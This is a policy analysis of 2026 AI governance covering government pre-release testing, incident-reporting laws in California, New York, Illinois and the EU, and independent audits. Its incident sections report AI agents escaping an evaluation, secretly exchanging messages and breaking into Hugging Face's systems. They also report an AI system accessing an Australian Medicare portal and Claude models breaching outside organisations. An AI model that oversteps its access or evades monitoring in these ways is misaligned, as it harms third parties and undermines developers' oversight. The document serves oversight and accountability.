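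TNW published its report on 26 June, and Forlini dates the model's general release to 9 July, so most users waited about two weeks. OpenAI cited no legal duty to limit the release. It called the preview the strongest path to broader availability, but argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and from people who defend computer networks.

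When OpenAI agreed, its main rival's newest models had been off the public market for two weeks. Fear of similar treatment probably made the request hard to refuse, although no published account shows that officials threatened OpenAI. According to *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source familiar with the later framework told Axios that it relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Voluntary testing can work well on that basis while officials are reasonable, but it gives companies little protection against unreasonable officials.

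### Access that foreign governments did not get

Governments outside the United States have had less influence. As of May 2026, the European Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos Preview but had not yet discussed access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber without being asked. UK AISI was the only European authority that had tested Mythos directly.

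Anthropic was only partly responsible for the slow progress. A Commission spokesperson avoided saying whether the Commission had formally asked for access. The Commission had not decided which EU body would use OpenAI's model, and it gave no specific plan for keeping such a model secure. A developer could reasonably want answers on both before handing over a powerful hacking tool. The AI Office's enforcement powers, including the power to evaluate models, did not take effect until August.

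In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI, according to a Financial Times report that TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relayed but did not verify. It was reportedly the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist. Anthropic gave no reason. In the same period, it gave the older Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

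US officials may have asked Anthropic not to share the model with foreign testers, but that is speculation. In ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a UK spokesperson mentioned that the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which would be hard to reconcile with a general block on such sharing. US officials may have given Anthropic and OpenAI different instructions, or Anthropic may have made its own choice.

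The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called that month for a law that would give UK AISI a statutory basis, Mondaq reports. Such a law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not force the US government to let an American company share the model. British customers might therefore get new models late or not at all.

### Whether testing should be mandatory

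Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require government testing of covered models. It was before two House committees later that month.

| | June 2026 order and framework | American AI Security Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Access for testers | Voluntary | Required before first release and after substantial modifications |
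| Main agencies | NSA names covered models; various officials review them | Commerce Department writes the rules; NSA reviews models |
| Length | Up to 30 days | 30 days, with a possible 30 more |
| Main risks | Hacking, in the order; national security risks, in the framework | Serious cyber threats, and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
| Effect on release | No approval needed | Developer generally has to carry out NSA recommendations first |
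| If the government is late | No rule known | Developer may release the model |

Developers would also have to tell the NSA about training, safety tests and plans for deployment. Gottheimer argues that private evaluators can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

The refusals support his case. Under a voluntary system, a developer can cooperate when it expects good results and decline when it does not, and a company that accepts a month of testing may fall behind one that refuses. A legal duty would delay both equally. The Fable 5 suspension also supports a statute, because it showed that the government could take a model off the market. Congress could replace improvised intervention with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

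The most obvious drawback is delay. A developer that substantially modified its main model every 90 days would have a new version under review for a third of the time, or two-thirds if the NSA always used its extension. Customers could keep using the previous version, but if the new one was better at repairing software, defenders would have to wait for it. A narrow definition of "substantial modification" would reduce these delays, but an update that made a model much more dangerous might then escape review.

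The bill's deadline limits delay, but the government needs enough capacity to meet it. If CAISI completed most of its 40 evaluations after its first agreements in August 2024, it averaged about two a month. The NSA would have to work faster if five developers each submitted a model in the same month. If the NSA missed the deadline, a developer could release a model the government had not properly examined. Without the deadline, a shortage of testers could keep a safe model off the market indefinitely. Congress would therefore need to pay for enough staff and computing power before the duty began, or apply the duty to only the most capable models at first.

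Mandatory testing would burden smaller developers more. Anthropic can assign technical staff to work with officials, while a start-up might have to take them away from building its product. A missed launch would also hurt a start-up more, because it may have no earlier model to sell. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calling the existing process a "de facto licensing regime" conducted in secret. A statute would address his complaint about secrecy but would write the licensing he objects to into law. Congress could reduce the burden by covering only models above a high capability threshold and having the government pay for secure test facilities.

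More testing would also put more models without safeguards within reach of thieves and careless users. Testers need these versions most, but they are also the most damaging to lose. UK AISI's experience in July suggests that even a specialist body can fail to contain a model. Any mandatory testing system should hold testers to security standards as strict as the developer's and require them to report their own accidents.

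Members of Congress have proposed other approaches. A June draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would give CAISI's voluntary agreements a statutory basis, which would make testing more stable, but companies could still refuse. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge so that people can see and question its decisions. Her argument is persuasive for setting criteria and hearing appeals, but the NSA may be better placed to judge models' hacking ability. Congress could have the NSA test models and a civilian office decide whether the findings justify a delay.

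Even a well-run mandatory review would miss some problems. Fable 5 had been through government testing before Amazon's findings led officials to restrict it. A statute would also need rules for models already on sale, including who can order a withdrawal, what evidence the developer must receive and how quickly an appeal must be heard. Unless Congress also limited the use of export controls, a developer could pass the NSA's review and still receive a directive like the one Anthropic received three days after launch.

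## Reporting safety incidents

California and the EU already require frontier developers to report certain incidents to a government office within a fixed time, and New York will from January 2027. A developer has to notice the event, preserve the evidence, check the event against each legal definition, work out which deadlines apply, and send and update the reports. Checking the definitions is the hardest step because they cover much less than most people would call a safety incident. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company's systems in July 2026, and it is unclear whether California law required OpenAI to report it.

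### Noticing an event and preserving the evidence

A developer's own monitoring will miss some incidents, especially when the damage happens on someone else's computers. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* therefore commits developers that sign the EU Code to checking police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases as well. It also requires them to help users, and companies that build on the model, to report incidents.

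Whoever first suspects an incident should save the logs, the prompts, the exact model version and a list of the systems the model could reach. The Code's drafters warn that such information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company becomes aware of an incident. For example, a company that deletes its agents' logs after a week could not reconstruct an incident it discovers a month after it happened.

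Saving evidence can conflict with stopping the damage. The law firm Freshfields describes draft EU guidance on this problem for high-risk AI systems, which have their own reporting rules. Under the draft, a provider may not change the system before telling the authorities if the change could distort a later study of the causes. Examples include replacing the components involved, overwriting datasets and disabling monitoring tools. The guidance was not written for frontier models, but their developers could sensibly do something similar by first cutting off the model's access, then copying everything, and only then making repairs.

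Staff should also record when they learned each relevant fact, who assessed the event and when they decided whether to report it, as the National Law Review (2026) advises for New York. These times may show whether a report was late. Each person in the chain needs a deputy, because a 72-hour deadline can run out over a long weekend.

### Comparing the event with the definitions

California requires reports of a "critical safety incident". The act, in AGORA's copy, lists four kinds, and each leaves out something important.

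| What California's definition covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury" | Theft of the weights, even by a hostile state, if nobody has been hurt yet |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Harm below the scale of a catastrophe |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Loss of control that damages only computers, data or finances |
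| A model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" | Open disobedience, and deception aimed only at users or outsiders |

Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and destroys $900 million of data without injuring anyone. Data can count as property because the act includes intangible property, but the damage is below the act's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk. The developer would probably have to report the event only if the model had also deceived the developer. If the model had injured one person, the developer would have to report the event regardless of the damage to property.

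Deception is the only kind of incident on the list that a developer must report even if no one has been harmed. The developer must report it only if it happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Without the first condition, developers would have to report deception that their tests elicited, which would discourage them from testing.

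According to Davis Wright Tremaine, New York's final definition is close to California's and includes the same exception for evaluations. An earlier version of the RAISE Act was broader. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* says it covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request. The National Law Review also lists theft or escape of the weights, critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of the model. Governor Hochul and the legislature dropped this wording when they brought the two states' laws closer together.

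In the EU, the equivalent term is "serious incident". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four results:

- "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health";
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
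- "serious harm to property or the environment".

The EU definition covers much more harm than California's, because a single death can be enough even if the developer never lost control of the model. If someone died after following a chatbot's medical advice, the developer might have to report it in Europe but not in California. But the EU definition covers fewer warning signs. It leaves out reversible disruption of infrastructure and near misses, such as a model deceiving its developer without causing harm.

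It is less clear whether hacking counts as a serious incident. The EU Code sets a deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks and theft of the weights, but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention such breaches, and under the Code the Act's definitions prevail. A company could therefore argue that a breach which caused none of the four results is not a serious incident. A regulator has good reason to reject that argument, because it would leave the deadline for breaches with very little effect. A careful signatory would report the breach, especially as a report is not an admission of wrongdoing under the Code.

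Most errors and complaints will meet none of these definitions. The company should still record why it decided that a borderline event did not qualify.

### Working out the deadlines

| Rule | Time limit | What starts the clock | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Discovering the incident | Cal OES |
| California, danger to life | 24 hours | Discovering that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | A suitable authority, such as the police |
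| New York, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief that it has | DIGIT |
| New York, danger to life | 24 hours | The same discovery as in California | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| Illinois | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Learning enough for a reasonable belief, for the 72 hours | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General |
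| EU Code, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becoming aware that the model was involved | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same | The same |
| EU Code, death | 10 days | The same | The same |
| EU Code, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | The same | The same |

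California's vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, had a 72-hour limit that SB 53 left out, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. New York chose 72 hours, and the period can start earlier than in California. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, it starts when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company can't always wait for its investigation to finish. California's act refers only to "discovering" the incident and does not define the word.

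Suppose an engineer finds logs at 9 am on Monday 1 March 2027 suggesting that a model deceived its monitors and broke into a hospital's network. The security team confirms this on Friday 5 March. If the logs were enough for a reasonable belief, the New York report would be due at 9 am on Thursday, a day before the confirmation. Under the EU Code, a reasonably likely suspicion is enough, so the report on the breach would be due by Saturday 6 March. The Californian report would be due on 16 March if the engineer discovered the incident, or on 20 March if the security team did. A developer could avoid this uncertainty by counting every deadline from the first credible sign of an incident.

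SB 53's 24-hour rule applies only when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk, and most events on California's list qualify only after someone has been harmed. If a developer learned that its model had helped a terrorist build a weapon for use the next day, SB 53, read literally, might not require a warning within 24 hours, because nobody would have been hurt yet and the model might not have deceived the developer. A responsible company would call the police anyway, but its written procedure should make clear that staff can do so without checking the definition first.

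The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* gives the two time limits and the recipients for reports under Illinois's law, SB 315, and Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) describes the reasonable-belief test. Sources differ on when the law's duties start. The Hoodline article gives an effective date of 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) appears to list incident reporting among duties that begin a year later. A developer that has prepared for New York's law could use the same procedure in Illinois from January 2027, so it has little reason to rely on the later date.

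### Notifying and amending

California requires incident reports to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a safety incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The act does not list the victim, the cause or the repair among the required contents. Illinois requires much the same information, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

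A signatory's first report under the EU Code must cover the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The signatory can leave gaps if it records what it does not yet know. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025) describes a form that the Commission issued in November 2025 to match these requirements.

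The first report should separate what the company knows from what it suspects. A company that says within 72 hours that nobody was harmed may have to withdraw the claim a week later, and a regulator may then ask whether the claim was misleading. If the company has looked for evidence of harm and found none, it is safer to write "We have found no evidence of harm so far."

In California and New York, a developer may amend its report when it learns more. Under the EU Code, a signatory must update the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. The final report includes an analysis of the root cause and any related pattern found in monitoring, such as earlier near misses. The signatory keeps its records of the incident for at least five years.

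In New York, a developer that sends the 24-hour warning to the police or another authority must still send the 72-hour report to the state, as Infobae (2026) explains. A large developer that fails to report an incident there faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that during an evaluation on 9 July, the models reached the open internet and then Hugging Face's production systems. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, dates the attack itself to 11–13 July. METR's separate investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000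 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then disclosed its role, and on 26 August OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published detailed reports. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, later said that OpenAI had also reported incidents to the AI Office, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. California keeps incident reports confidential, so the public cannot check whether OpenAI sent one to Cal OES.

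OpenAI probably had no duty to report the attack to California on the basis of harm. No public account describes a death, an injury or damage close to $1 billion. Hardwareluxx reports that the attack did not affect other customer-facing models, datasets or packages. The agents evaded control and carried out a cyberattack, and either can create a catastrophic risk under the act, but the definition seems to require more harm than the attack caused.

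The remaining ground for reporting is deception. OpenAI could argue that the exception applies because the attack took place in an evaluation designed to elicit hacking. This seems weak because the test was meant to measure attacks on assigned targets, not deception of OpenAI or escape from its controls. A better argument is that the agents got around controls without deceiving anyone, since exchanging messages on an unauthorised board does not by itself show an attempt to mislead OpenAI. The case for reporting would be much stronger if the agents disguised those messages or hid their actions from monitors, because hundreds of agents attacking a real company is also good evidence of increased catastrophic risk.

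The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research or development before putting them on the market. Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore doubt that the Act covers the incident, but a Commission official told Euronews that it could apply if a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market. KQED reports that one of the models was unreleased, which suggests that at least one other was already on the market, and the exclusion may not apply to that one. Signatories of the EU Code also promise to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including development before release.

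If the event was reportable and OpenAI first had enough evidence on 20 July, the reporting deadline would have been 25 July for a signatory to the EU Code (five days) and 4 August under California's rule (15 days). New York's 72-hour rule was not yet in force, but its deadline would have been 23 July. All three deadlines fall after Hugging Face's announcement, so the public would still have had its first warning from Hugging Face, even under the strictest rule. Other developers could still have learned the cause sooner from an official report, if the government had passed it on.

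### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI system accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

OpenAI took at least ten days to tell the government about the access, counting from 31 August, the latest date it could have learned of it. If it learned on 1 August, it took 40 days. Ten days is longer than New York's 72-hour deadline but within California's 15 days, and 40 days is longer than both. These deadlines are only benchmarks for OpenAI's speed, since neither applied. New York's law was not yet in force, and California's deadline covers reports of critical safety incidents to Cal OES, not warnings to a foreign government.

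The access also appears to fall outside California's definition, since there is no known injury, catastrophic damage or deception of OpenAI. Under the EU definition, misuse of health records could breach laws that protect fundamental rights, but only obligations under EU law count. The AI Office would therefore need a European connection, such as records belonging to people in the EU.

The larger delay was between the access and OpenAI's discovery of it, which took at least 44 days. A shorter reporting deadline would not have fixed this, because every deadline in the table runs from discovery, belief or awareness. A developer that monitors its agents poorly therefore gets more time than one that monitors them well. Lawmakers could reduce this unfairness by requiring developers to review agents' logs within a set period, or by counting the deadline from when a reasonably careful company would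 have found the incident.

### Anthropic's review of past tests

After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its past test runs. Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had accessed other organisations' production systems. Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), they dated back to April and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

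Three incidents in 140,000 runs is about one in 47,000, so a company that checked only a sample could easily miss them. A random 1% sample would have had about a 3% chance of including even one. Anthropic's full review was therefore much more useful than a spot check would have been, although the public didn't hear of the oldest incident until about three months after it happened.

None of the three incidents appears to meet California's definition, because the published accounts describe access to computers, not injuries or deception of Anthropic. The EU Code's five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches fits them better, but the doubt about tests before release applies here too, especially to the internal model. Virkkunen said that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had reported incidents to the AI Office.

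### What governments have received

Neither Cal OES nor the AI Office appears to have published a count of incident reports as of early December 2026. Virkkunen said the AI Office had received reports but lacked an overall picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press and had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She also thought the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

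Cal OES must report to the Legislature and the Governor every year, starting on 1 January 2027. The state's register entry for the report, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists that due date and shows no report filed so far. New York's DIGIT will also publish an annual summary of the reports it receives and any changes to the law it recommends, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

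California's report may not reveal much. It must be anonymised and aggregated, and it covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. The office has to review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. If it reports no incidents, readers will not know whether nothing went wrong with the models, the companies missed the problems, or every event fell outside the definition. Cal OES could make the figure more useful by also publishing the number of reports it judged not to qualify.

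### Confidentiality

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. In the EU, the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect reports to the AI Office.

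There are good reasons to keep incident reports confidential. A useful report may describe a weakness that the company has not yet fixed and that attackers could exploit. A company that expects its report to become public may also write as little as the law allows, and California's form allows a very short report.

But secrecy also keeps the information from other developers. Hardwareluxx suggests that the attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic's review. If so, public disclosure by one company led a competitor to find three incidents of its own. A confidential report to Cal OES would not have had that effect unless the state had warned the other developers. Officials could send such warnings promptly without the company's name or the technical details, but there are so few frontier developers that the others might guess which company it was.

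An incident procedure should also include notifying the victim, who may be the only one able to stop further damage. SB 53 does not require a developer to notify an organisation whose systems its model has broken into, though other laws or contracts may.

### Would wider definitions produce too many reports?

The usual objection to wider definitions is that regulators would receive too many trivial reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) made this argument to New York's Department of Financial Services, which now houses DIGIT, about a proposed change to the department's cybersecurity rules. The Chamber called the reporting triggers "likely to be unworkable", predicted over-reporting and asked for a materiality threshold, so that companies would report only important events. The concern is reasonable, although the Chamber represents businesses that would have had to comply and its comment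 was not about AI.

When OpenAI replayed employees' tasks with GPT-6 Astra, 34 of 54,218 tasks involved something a user would strongly object to. If the law required companies to report every such case, that rate would produce around 630 reports per million tasks. Most would describe minor mistakes. Officials reading them might overlook an important one, and companies would have a reason to monitor less so that they had less to report.

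California's definition, by contrast, is too narrow. It leaves out the theft of a frontier model's weights until someone gets hurt, though officials could help most before then. It also probably leaves out most of the incidents that alarmed governments in 2026. The scale of harm is a poor test of what to report to an early-warning system, because the same failure can cause little damage in one place and a disaster in another. OpenAI's agents, for example, could have done far more harm if they had broken into a hospital or a power company.

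Lawmakers could fix much of this by adding two events to the list: theft of a frontier model's weights, and a model's unauthorised entry into an outside organisation's systems. Both are specific enough for staff to recognise without a long legal debate. The second would have covered the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three incidents, and probably the Medicare case. Anthropic's review suggests that the number of reports would be manageable, since 140,000 runs would have produced three. The number would rise as companies use agents more widely, but at the same rate ten million runs would produce about 210 reports.

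Large developers could include less serious near misses in the internal-use summaries they already send Cal OES. They could attach a table showing how often models went beyond their instructions and what they changed as a result. Officials could then see a trend without opening a file on every event. A developer can do this without a new law by promising fuller reporting in its safety framework.

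## Independent audits of developers

Regulators get most of their information about frontier models from the companies that make them. Each developer writes its own framework, transparency reports and incident reports. An independent audit lets an outsider compare those documents with what the company did. As of early December 2026, no American law in force requires frontier developers to be audited. Illinois will be the first state to require audits, in January 2028, and California has passed two laws about auditors. Several bills in Congress would also require audits, but none has become law, according to Tam.

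### What an auditor can check

People use the word "audit" for three different jobs. A compliance auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, an evaluator tests a model, and a certifier decides whether a company's safeguards meet a standard that someone else wrote.

| Job | What the outsider needs to see | What opinion it can give | What it cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | The unredacted framework, a full list of models and releases, test logs and dated decisions | Whether the company did what it promised in a given period | Whether the promises were strict enough |
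| Model evaluation | The model itself, including a version without safeguards, and enough time and computing power to test it | What the model did in those tests | What it would do in situations nobody tried, or if it did not recognise the test |
| Certification | The safeguards, records of how they performed, and an agreed standard | Whether the safeguards met the standard on that date | Whether the standard is good enough, or whether a new attack will get through |

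Illinois requires a third-party auditor to check a company's compliance, but the auditor does not have to test any model. Even specialists can blur these two tasks, as when the law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require third-party audits "of artificial intelligence (AI) models".

Certification is the hardest to start because there is no agreed standard. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told a panel on 1 December that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure and against which standards. He suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection applies much less to a compliance audit, because the company's own framework supplies most of the standard.

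### Illinois's annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), but Illinois legislators of both parties supported the bill. It passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The law requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as one, whichever is later.

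The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of compliance with only one section, which covers the framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal use and misleading statements. Levi and his co-authors describe the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the whole act, but the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor would check whether the company followed its own procedure for identifying incidents, but would not have to check whether it told the state about them in time. A developer could ask for the wider check anyway, and probably should, since a late incident report can bring the same fine as a missing audit.

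The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The act does not expressly mention interviewing staff or running the model, so an auditor should secure the right to do both in its contract.

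The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority;
- the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed;
- the people involved, their conflicts of interest and the lead auditor's signature.

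Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It may make redactions for the same reasons as in its framework, such as to protect trade secrets or security. Officials who ask for the report are also entitled only to a redacted version under this section, which makes it hard for them to judge whether the redactions were justified. But the act exempts unredacted reports held by officials from public records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected the state to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through an investigation.

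The first audit reports under Illinois law may not appear until 2029. Developers must have a framework and hire an auditor starting on the same day, so an audit early in 2028 would have almost nothing to examine. The act also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is about 0.2% of that revenue, and a thorough audit might well cost more. The embarrassment of being the only developer without an audit may be a stronger incentive than the penalty.

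Levi and his co-authors suggest a trial audit before 2028 to find problems early. This is good advice, but a trial audit carries a risk in California, where breaking a framework is already a violation. Cooley (2026), another law firm, warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises developers to consider in advance how legal privilege applies. A developer that learns of a breach from a trial audit should fix it quickly, because a record showing that it knew of the breach and didn't fix it would look much worse than the breach alone.

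### Auditing one commitment

The hypothetical hacking clause in the section on frameworks shows how a compliance audit might work. The clause requires the company to test each model on 20 simulated networks before release or extensive internal use. If a model takes over five or more, the company must hold it back until its safeguards have withstood an attack by a separate team.

The auditor first needs a complete list of the occasions when the clause applied. Suppose the company lists 40 releases, updates and internal launches for the year. The auditor compares the list with the logs of the servers that run the models and finds an unlisted internal launch, a coding agent that 2,000 employees had used for three weeks before anyone tested it.

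The auditor next decides how many of the 41 cases to examine. If the company had broken the clause in four of them, a random sample of ten would miss all four about 31% of the time, and a sample of 20 about 6% of the time. With so few cases, it is better to check the documents for every one, and to recount the score from the raw logs wherever it was close to five.

For each case, the auditor checks that the company tested the same version it released and finished the test beforehand. If the score was five or more, it also looks for the separate team's report and a signed decision, both dated before the release. Suppose 38 cases are in order. The other three are:

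- the coding agent, which the company says employees did not use "extensively";
- an update that the company tested, trained for another week and released without a second test;
- a model that took control of six networks and went on sale on 3 May, two days before the separate team finished its attack. The safeguards held.

The framework doesn't settle the case of the coding agent because it never defined "extensively". The auditor can report the disagreement and recommend defining the term by a number of users or hours. The update is a deviation from the framework because the company never tested the version it released. How serious the deviation is depends on what the extra training changed.

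The model released on 3 May is the most serious case. The company released it without knowing that the safeguards would hold, and the clause existed to make it wait until it knew. The auditor should report a material deviation even if the company argues that no harm resulted, and might recommend that the release system block any model without the team's signed report.

It is harder to decide whether the company "substantially complied", a phrase the act does not define. The company got 38 of 41 cases (93%) right. But if only two of those models scored five or more, it failed in half of the cases where it should have held back a release under the clause. Readers would not learn this from an opinion that gave only the percentage.

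Even a perfect audit result would not show that a model is safe. A dangerous model could score below five by chance, and the company could then release it in full compliance with its framework. The auditor could still mention this weakness in its recommendations.

### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws to regulate AI auditors, though it does not require developers to hire them. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors, which the state's Government Operations Agency must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

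A registered auditor may not conduct an audit if it has a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It also may not seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit. An earlier draft barred an auditor from working for the company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final rule, an auditor could apparently seek a job there as soon as the audit ends, unless the general rule on independence prevents it. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these requirements if they meet certain conditions, presumably because their profession already has similar rules.

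SB 813 creates a higher status, the "independent verification organization", for auditors that show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. By 1 January 2028 the same agency must publish the criteria for this status and procedures for suspending or ending it. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organisations charge a market rate to the companies they assess, but not a fee that depends on the result.

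A developer gains very little by hiring such an organisation. The state does not endorse models, and developers do not need an audit to operate in California. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An early version of the bill, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves, offered much more. A court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise.

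Lawmakers were probably right to drop the presumption while nobody yet knows how well certification predicts safety, because the presumption would have made it harder for victims to win lawsuits against certified developers. But dropping it also removed developers' main reason to pay for certification, so demand may stay low until another law requires audits or insurers and large customers start asking for them.

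California's register may not be open when auditors begin work in Illinois, because it does not have to open until a year later. An Illinois audit also might not count as a "covered AI audit", because SB 813 defines the term as an audit of controls "necessary for compliance with state law", which most naturally means California's law.

### Evaluators in Europe, New York and inside the companies

Developers that sign the EU Code promise more outside testing than any American state requires. Besides running their own evaluations, they agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks. The Code's safety chapter excuses a signatory from using outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been fully assessed, or if the signatory searched early, for example with a public call, and found no one qualified. In the second case, it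 must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions are reasonable, but they give the developer a lot of discretion. The developer is the first to judge whether two models are similar, even though a small update can change a model's behaviour. The exception for a failed search could also become routine if evaluators remain scarce. The AI Office can check whether a signatory searched in good faith by asking when it started looking, whom it approached and what terms it offered.

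In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies as part of a wider plan to slow development. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Later that month, both companies also signed the White House Accord, which includes outside assessment.

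An embedded evaluator could see models that never reach the public and watch the company make decisions that an annual auditor has to reconstruct from records. In the case covered by the audit above, an embedded evaluator could have objected on 3 May, before the model went on sale. But an evaluator who works with a company's staff every day may come to see its problems as they do. The pledges will be worth much more if evaluators can publish without the company's permission and the company cannot remove them for unwelcome findings.

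New York is building a source of expertise that developers do not control. The Binghamton University centre that will help DIGIT review frameworks has $55 million in donations and capital, The Paypers reports. Its reviewers could consider whether five networks out of 20 is a sensible limit, which an Illinois auditor does not have to do. But they may not see the internal records that show whether a company kept to the limit. The centre should also publish its donors' names, because money from AI companies or their investors would bring back the conflict of interest that public funding is meant to avoid.

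### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not on the list. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company agrees to four steps:

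1. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
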